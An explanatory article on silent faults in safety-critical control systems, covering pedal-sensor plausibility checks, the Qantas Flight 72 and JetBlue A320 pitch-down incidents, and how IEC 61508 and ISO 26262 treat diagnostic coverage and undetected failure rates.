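# Silent faults in safety-critical control systems and the recording of corrupted outputs

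## How a control system computes a command and checks itself

A safety-critical control system consists of a computer, sensors and actuators, and its malfunction can kill or injure people or damage property. Such systems move the control surfaces of airliners, set the power of car engines and hold chemical reactors at a safe temperature. They test themselves while they run and raise an alarm when a test fails. A silent fault produces a wrong output that reaches the rest of the system without any check raising an alarm. If the system also has a recorder that takes its data from the corrupted path, it records the wrong value as if it were correct.

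### From the pedal to the wheels

In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the engine, but in modern cars a sensor reads the pedal and software determines how much power the driver gets. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020), a study for the US road-safety regulator, describes the path from pedal to motor in a typical electric car. The sensor turns the angle of the pedal into a voltage. A computer called the powertrain control module converts the voltage into a desired torque (the turning force of the motor) and reconciles it with requests from other systems, such as cruise control and stability control. It then sends a torque command to a second computer, the inverter controller, which calculates how much current the motor needs to produce that torque and switches the transistors that supply it.

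Other sensors measure the motor's current, position and speed, and the inverter controller adjusts its switching until the measurements match the command. This is feedback, and the closed path it forms is called a control loop. Petrol cars have control loops too. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation Appendix C*, from 2011, describes one that holds the throttle at the commanded position. It consists of the throttle motor with its mechanism, the chip that drives the motor, two throttle position sensors, a main processor, a second processor, and the software on both processors.

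Feedback compensates for a stiff valve or a warm motor, but not for a wrong command. If the software mistakenly commands a wide-open throttle, the loop opens the throttle wide, the position sensors show that it is open, and the measurement matches the command.

An analogue-to-digital converter between the sensor and the software turns the sensor's voltage into a whole number, or count. Belt (2023) gives an example in *EDR Accelerator Pedal Data Can Be Wrong* (an EDR, or event data recorder, is the unit in a car that stores a few seconds of data around a crash). The pedal sensor runs on a 5-volt supply, but the converter accepts at most 3.3 volts, so a pair of resistors first scales the signal down. A 12-bit converter then gives 0 for no voltage and 4095 for its maximum. A sensor voltage of 4.0 V is scaled to 2.64 V and converted to a count of 3276. The software multiplies the count back up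 to recover 4.0 V, and every later step uses this calculated number, not the voltage itself.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. Most follow the scheme in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect or disturbance in hardware or software. An error is a wrong value or state inside the system. A failure occurs when the system's delivered behaviour departs from what is required. A fault may cause an error, which may cause a failure.

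A single flipped bit can show how a fault leads to an error and then to a failure. Suppose the driver holds the pedal at 10 per cent of its travel and the software stores this as the whole number 10, which is 0001010 in binary. An energetic particle strikes the memory cell for the digit worth 64 and changes its 0 to a 1. This flip, called a single event upset, is the fault, and it does no lasting damage to the chip. The memory now holds 1001010, or 74, and that wrong number is the error. The module fails when the software reads the number and the module requests the torque for a pedal pressed 74 per cent of the way down.

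The chain often stops early. If the software writes a fresh pedal reading into the cell before anything uses the old one, the error disappears unnoticed. As Avižienis and colleagues stress, many errors never reach the outside of the system, because the software overwrites them, never needs the affected data, or has a second copy to use instead. A fault can also lie dormant without producing an error. A bit of memory stuck at 0 does no harm as long as the stored number needs a 0 in that place.

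Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The module's wrong torque request is a failure of the module but an external fault for the inverter controller that receives it. The inverter controller may then work correctly and supply exactly the current that the wrong request calls for. The car as a whole fails only when it pulls away against the driver's wish.

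Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against the "required" function, meaning what the system should do. The written specification may describe that function badly. Software that follows a mistaken specification exactly still fails, and its makers may recognise the failure only from its consequences.

Random hardware faults arise from causes such as wear, radiation and heat, and they strike one unit at a time. NC State University's *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture for engineering students, gives examples: a voltage regulator dies, a connection opens, a bit in memory flips. Systematic faults are mistakes in the design or the software. The lecture's examples include code that corrupts data shared with other parts of the program, and an endless loop in a routine that takes priority over everything else. Every copy of the product carries the same mistake and goes wrong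 under the same conditions. Software doesn't wear out, according to the lecture, but is faulty from the start. Hardware designs contain mistakes too, and processor makers publish lists of them, called errata, for chips already on sale.

Engineers can estimate how often a resistor fails from a large number of identical ones, but they have no such figure for software. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which NC State University reproduces, warns that historical data cannot supply the probability that a single software function will fail. It instead bases the assessment on how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. The same limit applies to diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that a system's own checks detect, because calculating it requires a failure rate.

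Faults also differ in how long they last. A broken wire is a permanent fault, which lasts until someone repairs it, while a flipped bit is transient and disappears at the next write to the memory cell. A software mistake counts as permanent, but it may look transient to the driver. If it acts only under a rare combination of inputs and internal states, the trouble appears once, goes away after a restart and does not recur in the workshop. Avižienis and colleagues classify such elusive mistakes and transient hardware faults together as intermittent faults because their effects look so similar. An engineer who finds a car in perfect order after an incident therefore cannot tell from that alone whether a particle flipped a bit, a programmer made a mistake, or there was no fault at all.

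### Two sensors that must agree

A single pedal sensor would leave the software with no means of telling a wrong voltage from a right one, so long as the voltage was a possible one. Carmakers fit two. In the pedal that Belt describes, sensor A rises from 0.50 V with the pedal released to 4.0 V with the pedal on the floor, while sensor B rises from 0.25 V to 2.0 V. If x is the pedal travel, from 0 to 1, then

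A = 0.50 + 3.50x and B = 0.25 + 1.75x,

so that A = 2B wherever the pedal stands. Pedals like this exist in production cars: a third-party workshop database for the Volkswagen group, vis4vag, has a test in which one sensor must read about twice the other, within a percentage tolerance. Two identical sensors would be simpler, but they would have a weakness. If their signal wires touched, both lines would carry the same voltage and seem to agree. With a ratio of two to one, the same contact breaks the pattern.

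The software can now apply plausibility checks, which test whether a value is possible given its range, its rate of change or other signals. The range check tests whether each voltage lies between its lowest and highest proper value. A real system allows a little margin so that electrical noise on a released pedal does not set off the alarm. The ratio check tests whether A equals 2B within some tolerance. Belt puts the range check first and the ratio check second. A third test converts each voltage into a percentage of pedal travel and requires the two to agree to within 10 per cent. His sequence is a general reconstruction, and carmakers differ in the details; some, for instance, add a test of how fast the pedal seems to move.

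Belt gives no figure for the tolerance of the ratio check, but a limit can be worked out from his third test. The travel according to A is (A − 0.50)/3.50, and according to B it is (B − 0.25)/1.75, which equals (2B − 0.50)/3.50. The difference between them is (A − 2B)/3.50, so the third test compares the same quantity as the ratio check, in different units. If 10 per cent means ten points of full travel, the largest disagreement that can pass is 0.35 V. The table uses that figure for a pedal held at 20 per cent.

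| Condition | A | B | A − 2B | Range check | Ratio check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors healthy | 1.20 V | 0.60 V | 0 V | passes | passes |
| Signal wire of B broken | 1.20 V | about 0 V | 1.20 V | fails | would fail |
| A has drifted up by 0.20 V | 1.40 V | 0.60 V | 0.20 V | passes | passes |
| A has drifted up by 0.40 V | 1.60 V | 0.60 V | 0.40 V | passes | fails |

A broken wire is easy to detect. With nothing connected, the scaling resistors pull the converter's input down to about 0 V, which no pedal position produces. The scales start at 0.25 V and 0.50 V so that a broken wire cannot be mistaken for a released pedal. A short circuit to the 5-volt supply is detectable in the same way, because it produces a voltage above the pedal's range.

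Drift is harder to detect because 1.40 V is a valid reading for sensor A, corresponding to a pedal pressed about 26 per cent of the way. Only the comparison with B reveals it, and only once the gap exceeds the tolerance. Until then the car runs on a slightly wrong value. If the software averages the two percentages, a drift just short of 0.35 V adds about five percentage points to the calculated pedal position, an error a driver would probably correct without noticing.

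A designer could reduce the tolerance but not eliminate it. Sensors, resistors and converters vary slightly from unit to unit and with temperature, so even a healthy pair of sensors never keeps the ratio exactly. A very tight tolerance stops healthy cars, while a loose one misses real drift. Even with a perfect tolerance, the ratio check detects only disagreement between the sensors. If one sensor is wrong, the check cannot identify which, and if both are wrong in the same proportion, it detects no fault. Belt bases a disputed theory of unintended acceleration on this last possibility.

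### When a check fails

The most familiar response to a failed check is for the control unit to store a diagnostic trouble code. A mechanic can read the code later, and in many cases a dashboard warning lamp lights up at once. The absence of a code shows only that no check failed, not that there was no fault. NASA's team, looking for causes of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, concentrated on failures that could open the throttle further without setting a code.

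A stored code does not by itself protect anybody, so the system must also stop acting on the bad value. It can send the value with a validity flag that marks it as unusable. The receiving unit must then substitute another value, perhaps the last good one or an estimate from other signals. The system can also switch to a backup. In the electric car of Becker and colleagues, the powertrain control module may be able to bypass a faulty inverter controller and cut off the motor current directly.

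The strongest response is to move to a safe state, a way of operating in which the remaining risk is acceptable. An oven can simply be switched off, but cutting power to a car on a motorway can be dangerous. Becker and colleagues put sudden loss of propulsion in the most demanding class of the carmakers' safety standard, alongside uncontrolled acceleration. Their examples of safe states therefore become more restrictive in steps. With one faulty pedal sensor, the car may still deliver torque, but it builds up more slowly so that the driver has time to react. With two faulty sensors, the car ignores the pedal and drives on at a limited speed, set somewhat above the crawl of a car whose driver has released the pedal. Torque is set to zero only when no milder response is enough. Belt's sequence is harsher, and sets torque to zero as soon as the two sensors disagree. Neither choice is clearly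 right, because the gentler one keeps the car moving on a signal that the system can no longer confirm, while the harsher one may leave it without power in fast traffic. An aircraft has to go on flying, so it cannot use the harsher option, and its designers include spare channels that can take over.

Becker and colleagues also require the car to reach its safe state within a fixed interval after the fault. The interval must be short enough to prevent the hazard, but they leave its length to the designers. The wrong value may still be driving the motor during that interval.

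A recorder stores a history of measurements and commands so that investigators can later reconstruct what the machine did. It is usually separate from the alarm. Becker and colleagues list one requirement for storing trouble codes and another for logging pedal readings, torque requests and driver actions, and a car can meet either one without the other.

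## What makes a fault silent

Whether a fault is silent depends on both the fault and the checks around it. The flipped bit that changed a stored pedal position from 10 per cent to 74 produced a value that a real pedal can reach, so a range check would accept it. If the stored number also has a bit worth 128 and a particle flips that bit instead, the result is 138 per cent, which a range check would reject at once. Without the range check, 138 would also go undetected. With a limit on how fast the stored position may change, the jump to 74 would set off an alarm too.

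Whether a fault is silent depends on which checks could detect the error it causes, so a claim that a fault is silent is incomplete unless it names those checks. The claim also has to specify who or what would receive the alarm, since an entry in a maintenance log doesn't help a pilot, and a warning lamp doesn't stop a computer from using a bad number. Timing matters too, because an alarm can come before the wrong output takes effect, at the same time, or afterward.

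### Five ways past the checks

Sometimes no check exists where the error arises. In the pedal example, the particle struck after the software had compared the two sensors and found they agreed. A comparison of sensor voltages cannot detect later damage to the stored result.

A check can miss a fault when the wrong value is plausible, as with the pedal sensor that drifts by 0.20 V. Designers can catch more of these faults by comparing more signals, but they cannot catch all of them, because every comparison needs some tolerance.

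A computer can also send a correct value under the wrong label. Computers in a vehicle exchange messages, each containing a number and a label that identifies the quantity. Suppose a computer correctly measures a road speed of 60 but sends it under the label for pedal position. Any test of how the computer obtained the number will pass, because the sensor and the calculation both worked correctly. The number also looks normal to the receiver, because 60 is an ordinary pedal position.

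A fault can be silent because the check meant to detect it has failed. If a flipped bit changes the ratio check's stored tolerance from 0.35 V to 3.5 V, the check still runs but accepts deviations it should reject. Such a failure is hard to notice in service because the check reports the same result as a working check that has found no fault.

Finally, the software may correctly execute a wrong requirement. Self-tests compare a machine with its specification, so they pass even when the specification is wrong. A second computer that repeats the calculation from the same specification produces the same wrong answer, so comparing the two outputs does not reveal the error.

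### Latent faults and fail-silent units

A latent fault does no harm alone and stays hidden until a second fault occurs, whereas a silent fault is already sending wrong output. While both pedal sensors work, the module's output is correct and the widened tolerance is only a latent fault. Once a sensor drifts by a volt, the drift is a silent fault, because the widened tolerance keeps it from being detected.

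The term "fail-silent" means nearly the opposite of "silent fault". A fail-silent unit stops sending output when it detects a fault in itself, so that other units can detect the gap and take over. The fault may also set off an alarm.

The flight control computers of the Airbus A330 follow this principle. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes how they work. Each computer has two channels with separate processors, memories and power supplies. One channel calculates the commands, and the other repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the results differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer drops out, a fault message appears and the next computer takes over. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, which makes the same coding mistake less likely in both, but they worked from one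 specification. The comparison therefore cannot detect the error when both channels receive the same wrong input and follow the same unsuitable rule.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, left Singapore for Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units. The air data part of each unit supplies quantities such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and the inertial part supplies the aircraft's attitude and motion. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down when they calculate that a stall is near.

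About three hours into the flight, at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began to send brief wrong values, or spikes, on all its flight parameters. The other two units worked normally throughout. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the spikes began, and the pilots were soon receiving a stream of cautions. One indicated a fault in the inertial part of unit 1, but none indicated a fault in the air data part or a problem with the flight controls.

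The fault was thus only partly silent. Unit 1 marked its inertial data as invalid but sent out its air data, including angle of attack, as valid. This was probably because the two kinds of error behaved differently. Each inertial value builds on earlier ones, so one wrong value corrupts all that follow, and the inertial output soon became absurd. The air data were correct between the spikes. The flight computers judged the two sets of data separately, so the alarm for the inertial data gave no protection against the faulty air data. The crew action shown on the warning display was to switch the source of attitude and heading to unit 3, which left the angle of attack from unit 1 in use.

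The flight computers had a defence against bad angle-of-attack values. They compared the three sensors' values 25 times a second. If one value differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over a second, they rejected air data from the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight, without alerting the crew. For their calculations they normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, rather than the more usual middle value of all three, because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. In a sideslip (when the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air), both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1.

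To keep a sudden deviation out of the average, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then used the average of the current readings from sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without checking against the threshold or limiting how far the value could jump. After that, the limit on the rate of change applied again. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation, and the table uses its figures.

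| Time from start of first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used by the flight computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, the average |
| 0 s | spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| First spike over, less than 1 s | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, still from memory |
| 1.2 s, second spike present | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26°, the new average |
| About 1.6 s, second spike over | about 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

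Each rule suits the errors its designers had in mind. If a value jumps and stays wrong, the computers reject it after one second, before the remembered value expires. If a value drifts, they reject it in the same way once it crosses the threshold. A single short spike has ended by the time the computers check the sensor again, and further spikes within the 1.2 seconds have no effect. Only a short spike followed by another that was present 1.2 seconds after the first began could get through, and unit 1 sent such a pair.

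The computers calculated an angle of attack far above the stall limit and moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees. Stall protection supplied 4 of those degrees, and a correction for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed supplied the other 6. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds his input had no effect.

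At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 people received hospital treatment.

Within seconds the system reported a pitch fault in flight computer 1. The two channels of each computer read the sensors at slightly different moments, so during the upset they calculated slightly different elevator positions, and the comparison between them failed. The alarm was a by-product of the pitch-down and did not mean that the system had detected the bad angle of attack. Flight computer 1 was working as designed. Flight computer 2 took over the elevators and received the same spikes. Two minutes and 41 seconds after the first pitch-down, a more complicated sequence of at least four spikes caused it to command a second,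 milder one. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first upset.

A fault can set off alarms and still be silent if the alarms result from the corrupted data and not from a check that detected the fault. The crew heard stall and overspeed warnings until the end of the flight. The stall warnings came from a system that used the false angle of attack as if it were correct, and the overspeed warnings appear to have come from corrupted status data. The captain did notice that something was wrong. His airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated while the first officer's stayed steady, so he distrusted his display and flew by the other instruments. But he could not pass that information to the flight computers, which went on using sensor 1.

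The flight computers' comparison is a harder case because it did detect the first spike of each pair. It substituted a remembered value, raised no alarm, and accepted the next reading after 1.2 seconds. Engineers call this masking, which means hiding an error so that the system can keep working. Masking keeps an aircraft flying through momentary disturbances, which usually don't need to be reported, but it also means that a unit can malfunction repeatedly without anyone finding out.

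The Flight 72 accident involved several of the five routes. Unit 1 had no check for this kind of error, and many of its values were probably mislabelled. The flight computers then correctly executed an unsuitable rule. That rule had been a latent fault since Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed it. It is not known to have caused any other pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Airbus has since redesigned the rule.

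### What the spikes revealed

The evidence for wrong labels comes from the spikes. The units sent each value as a 32-bit word, with eight bits for the label, 19 available for the value and two for its status. Each bit in the value represents twice as much as the one below it, but the amount depends on the label. The same bit represents 45 degrees in an angle-of-attack word and 32,768 feet in an altitude word.

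The first spike in the recorded angle of attack was 50.625 degrees, the sum of a 45-degree bit and a 5.625-degree bit. Read as altitude, the same two bits are worth 32,768 and 4,096 feet, or 36,864 feet together. The aircraft was at 37,000 feet. The flight data recorder could not have kept the remaining 136 feet in an angle-of-attack reading, because its smallest step there corresponds to 256 feet. During the descent, a spike of 16.875 degrees appeared when the aircraft was at 12,492 feet. Its two bits, worth 11.25 and 5.625 degrees, correspond to 8,192 and 4,096 feet, or 12,288 feet together. The remaining 204 feet are also below the recorder's resolution.

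The Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, gave much stronger evidence of the pattern than those two matches, which could be coincidence. The aircraft was cruising at Mach 0.82, yet most of the Mach spikes at that height read 0.128, which has the same bit pattern as its altitude of 37,000 feet. As the aircraft descended, the spike values fell with its altitude. The ATSB found that 88 per cent of the Mach spikes exactly matched the altitude at that moment. Only 28 per cent of the airspeed spikes did, and later spikes in the angle of attack repeated old values after the altitude had changed. Those repeats may have come from memory or from another parameter that stayed constant. The recorder kept too little of the unit's output for the investigators to tell which.

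The spikes also helped investigators locate the error. The unit corrects its altitude reading for the angle of attack. If a false value of 50 degrees had entered before that calculation, the altitude would have jumped too, but the investigators found no such link across a large number of spikes. The fault therefore acted after the unit had calculated its air data. The central processor module was the only part that directly handled air data, inertial data and the self-test records, and it also assembled the outgoing data words.

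Each word carried a parity bit, set to make the number of ones odd, so that a receiver could reject the word if a single bit changed in transit. But a later module added this bit, after the processor had paired the label with the value. A word with the wrong label for its value therefore still received a correct parity bit, and receivers had no reason to reject it.

The unit's built-in tests covered almost every problem its makers had thought of, but none was designed to detect this one. At Airbus's request, the maker later modified the unit to better detect failures of this kind. A modified unit could then detect a hardware fault that would have been silent in an old one.

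The trigger for the fault remains unknown. The investigators considered a software mistake, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including signals from a naval communication station near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. They could neither confirm nor exclude a high-energy particle striking a chip in the processor module. Their best explanation was a single, rare type of trigger combined with hardware slightly more susceptible to it than usual. The unit malfunctioned until somebody switched it off, and it worked normally after a restart. This is consistent with a corrupted memory cell, but also with other temporary disturbances.

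Three occurrences are known in more than 128 million hours of operation, or about one in 43 million hours. Two involved the same unit on the same aircraft, in September 2006 and on Flight 72. The third, in December 2008, involved another unit on another Qantas A330, and on that flight the air data part was off after only 24 seconds of spikes. This rate met Airbus's specification for undetected failures. It also leaves very little to study, and the count includes only cases that somebody recognised. Spikes that caused no upset might well have been taken for an ordinary instrument fault.

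### The JetBlue pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to a record from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

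Unlike Flight 72, this event produced a fault message that identified a possible source. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026) quotes the airline's report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which contains the words "F/CTL ELAC 2 PITCH FAULT". An ELAC, or elevator aileron computer, is one of the computers that move the A320's control surfaces. JetBlue's technicians used flight recorder data to identify ELAC 2 as the cause, replaced it, and found no further fault. Finding no further fault is little evidence about the old computer, since they were testing the new one. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) notes that the FAA classified the event as a "warning indication", but that category doesn't show when the warning came.

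Once an alarm tells the mechanic where to look, the fault is no longer silent to the mechanic, even if the alarm failed to prevent the effect. Whether it was silent for the passengers depends on the order of events. If ELAC 2 sent a wrong command and the fault message came after the elevators moved, the fault was silent for as long as it could do harm. If the computer's checks caught the fault first and the aircraft pitched down while another computer was taking over, the original fault was never silent, and the response to it caused the injuries.

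*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), offers a hint in favour of the latter order. It describes an uncontrolled pitch-down of four to five seconds that "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". However, that sentence rests on the first notification from the US authorities, and the NTSB's later account does not repeat it. Flight 72 is another reason for caution, because there the pitch-down caused the pitch fault message and the change of computers followed. An alarm also has to make the system stop using the bad value. On Flight 72 it did not, and the spikes reached the next computer.

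It is hard to tell the cause of a fault from the message alone. In 1996, an airliner was climbing out of Boston, about 600 feet above the ground, when its nose dropped two or three degrees just as the crew received an "ELAC 2 PITCH FAULT" message (NTSB Reports, 1996). That was almost three decades before the software at issue in the JetBlue case.

On 28 November, four weeks after the JetBlue event, Airbus (2025) announced that analysis of a recent event had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its notice to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, described a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC when it ran software version L104. Both statements are about what radiation can do to the system, not about whether a particle struck Flight 1230's computer.

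Cosmic rays and solar particles can cause single event upsets, like the flipped bit in the pedal example, at any altitude, but an aircraft at cruising height has less air above it to absorb the radiation. The broader term, single event effect, also covers permanent damage. Airliners do not normally carry the radiation-hardened chips that many satellites use. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that these chips are bigger, heavier, slower and need more power, and that aircraft designers rely mainly on redundancy, backed by error-correcting memory and software checks.

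New software can make a computer more vulnerable to particles, even though software does not attract radiation. The same bit flip can hit a value that the old program never used or always verified, but that the new program uses without a check. If Airbus's account is right, the ELAC shows that whether a fault is silent depends on the program as well as the fault, since the program changed while the hardware and radiation stayed the same.

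The authorities acted on the same day as Airbus. The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The fix was to return to the earlier version, L103+. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reports that the withdrawal affected around 6,000 aircraft, most of which needed only a quick update in the cockpit. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), from the US regulator, the FAA, estimates that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, with three hours of work on each.

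According to the FAA, EASA issued the November order because of a malfunction of the ELAC, which Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified as a "possible contributing factor". Both agencies feared an elevator movement that could exceed the aircraft's structural limits, which would be far worse than the loss of 100 feet. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the November order. It kept the ban on L104 and allowed approved later computers as well as L103+. It still described the malfunction as a possible contributing factor and did not mention radiation.

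The NTSB has established the height, the smooth air, the loss of altitude and the injuries. According to its preliminary report of January 2026, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), investigators had retrieved the flight recorders and watched the examination of the ELACs at Thales, the manufacturer, in France, and other parts had gone to their makers for tests. The board's only statement about the cause was that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. The board, too, did not mention radiation. The investigation was still open in August 2026, and the board had issued neither a probable cause nor a later report.

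EASA, the FAA and the NTSB all rely on Airbus's preliminary assessment of the ELAC's role, so the agreement among the four bodies rests on a single analysis. That assessment carries weight because Airbus has the design documents and a strong interest in finding the right fault. The concern about the software could still be justified if something other than a particle upset the computer on that flight.

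Daniels, an outside engineer who helped write the main standard for aircraft software, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and whose critical data the software did not protect well enough, though he calls this a guess. He also suspects that upsets are common at cruising altitude and that most designs tolerate them, which would explain why a weak version caused trouble so soon after its release. Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* quotes Fan Lei of the University of Surrey, who treats the link between the A320 grounding and cosmic radiation as established. Airbus's analysis supports the link, but the NTSB has not confirmed it.

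A precise timeline of the elevator movement, the fault message and the change of computer would show whether the fault was silent when the aircraft pitched down. A record of corrupted values inside the ELAC would help test the explanation that radiation caused the fault. Daniels worked on landing gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept a count of corrupted values in permanent memory. If the ELAC kept no such record, the next write or restart may have erased a flipped bit. Investigators may then be unable to confirm or rule out a particle strike, as happened after Flight 72.

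## How much of the failure rate stays undetected

Before a safety system goes into service, its designers have to estimate how often it will fail without any of its checks detecting the failure. They start with the hardware's failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, and split it according to whether the failures could cause harm and whether the system's own checks detect them.

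### Four classes of failure

In this example, a chemical reactor has a shutdown system. A sensor measures the temperature, and a computer closes the feed valve if the reactor gets too hot. In normal operation, the valve stays open. A failure is safe if the reactor remains protected, even if production stops unnecessarily. It is dangerous if it would prevent a needed shutdown. The rates in the table are invented but realistic.

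| Class | Example | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, detected | The valve's coil burns out, a spring closes the valve and a position switch reports it | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Safe, undetected | The sensor drifts upwards by two degrees, so a shutdown would come slightly early | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dangerous, detected | A memory test finds a damaged cell in which the computer keeps the shutdown temperature | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
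| Dangerous, undetected | The valve seizes in the open position while nothing is trying to move it | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Diagnostic coverage (DC) concerns only the dangerous failures. Here the checks detect 1.8 of every 2.0, so the coverage is 90 per cent. If λ_D is the dangerous rate, the rate that stays undetected is

λ_DU = λ_D × (1 − DC) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.10 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The seized valve remains seized until somebody tries to close it. Plants therefore carry out a full test at fixed intervals, in this case once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A valve that seizes at a random moment has on average been useless for half the interval by the time the test finds it. The average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a single-channel system does not work when the reactor needs it, is therefore roughly

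PFD ≈ λ_DU × T/2 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,380 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴,

where T is the test interval. That is about one failed shutdown in 1,100. With 99 per cent coverage the result is a tenth of that, 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. To gain as much without better coverage, the plant would have to run the full test every five weeks.

The formula works as long as λ_DU × T is far below 1, and here it is about 0.002. It leaves out the time the system spends under repair after a detected failure, which adds only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at eight hours per repair. It also assumes that the yearly test finds every undetected failure. If the test finds only 90 per cent of them and the others remain until the plant replaces the equipment after ten years, the probability of failure nearly doubles. The failures that the test finds then contribute 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the others 8.8 × 10⁻⁴.

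### What the standards require

Makers of industrial systems follow IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and carmakers follow ISO 26262, which adapts it to road vehicles. The figures here come from the second editions of IEC 61508 (2010) and ISO 26262 (2018). Committees have been preparing a third edition of each.

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only on demand, level 3 requires an average probability of failure between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and level 4 requires one between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Judged by this probability alone, the shutdown system would reach level 3 with 90 per cent coverage and level 4 with 99 per cent.

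Under the first of its two routes, the standard also sets a limit based on the safe failure fraction, the share of the whole failure rate that is either safe or detected. In the table this is 3.8 out of 4.0, or 95 per cent. A single channel built around a complex part such as a processor is then limited to level 2. With 99 per cent coverage, the fraction rises to 99.5 per cent and the limit to level 3. A designer can raise the fraction by adding parts that fail safely, without reducing the risk from the seized valve. The 2010 edition partly closed this loophole by excluding failures that have no effect from the calculation.

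An accelerator pedal is in use whenever the car is moving, so its designers need a probability of failure per hour rather than per demand. ISO 26262 gives three targets for ASIL D, its highest integrity level.

| Metric | Target | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 99% | The share of the hardware failure rate that cannot, by one undetected fault, directly cause the hazard |
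| Latent-fault metric | at least 90% | Of the remaining failure rate, the share that does not lie hidden until a second fault makes it dangerous |
| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures | below 10⁻⁸ per hour | The average hourly probability that random hardware failures cause the hazard |

The flipped bit that widened the tolerance of the pedal's ratio check, for example, belongs under the latent-fault metric.

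A system can meet the percentage targets and still exceed the hourly limit. Suppose a pedal module had the failure rates of the shutdown system and 99 per cent coverage, and that every undetected dangerous failure could cause unwanted acceleration. Its single-point metric would pass at 99.5 per cent, but its rate of undetected dangerous failures would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, twice the limit. All three metrics cover only random hardware failures, so the unsuitable rule in the flight computers of Flight 72 would not have affected any of them.

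Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by running the product before it goes on sale. To show it with 95 per cent confidence, a maker would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one unit. Engineers therefore have to calculate the rate, which requires a list of the ways the hardware can fail.

### Coverage depends on the list of faults

The usual method is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis. Engineers list every part, look up its failure rate in a handbook or in field data, and divide that rate among the ways the part can fail. A resistor, for example, can break, short-circuit or change its value. For each entry they judge whether the failure is dangerous and what share of such failures the checks would detect. The coverage of the whole system is then

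DC = (sum of rate × detected share) / (sum of rates),

where both sums run over the dangerous entries in the list. A fault that nobody has listed appears in neither sum, so it cannot lower the result.

Suppose the listed dangerous failures add up to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the checks detect 99 per cent of them. Suppose also that the hardware can fail in a way that nobody thought of, at 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and that no check detects it. The true coverage is then about 94 per cent, and the true undetected rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, six times the calculated rate. The safety file still gives 99 per cent, which is correct for the listed failures but leaves out the unlisted one.

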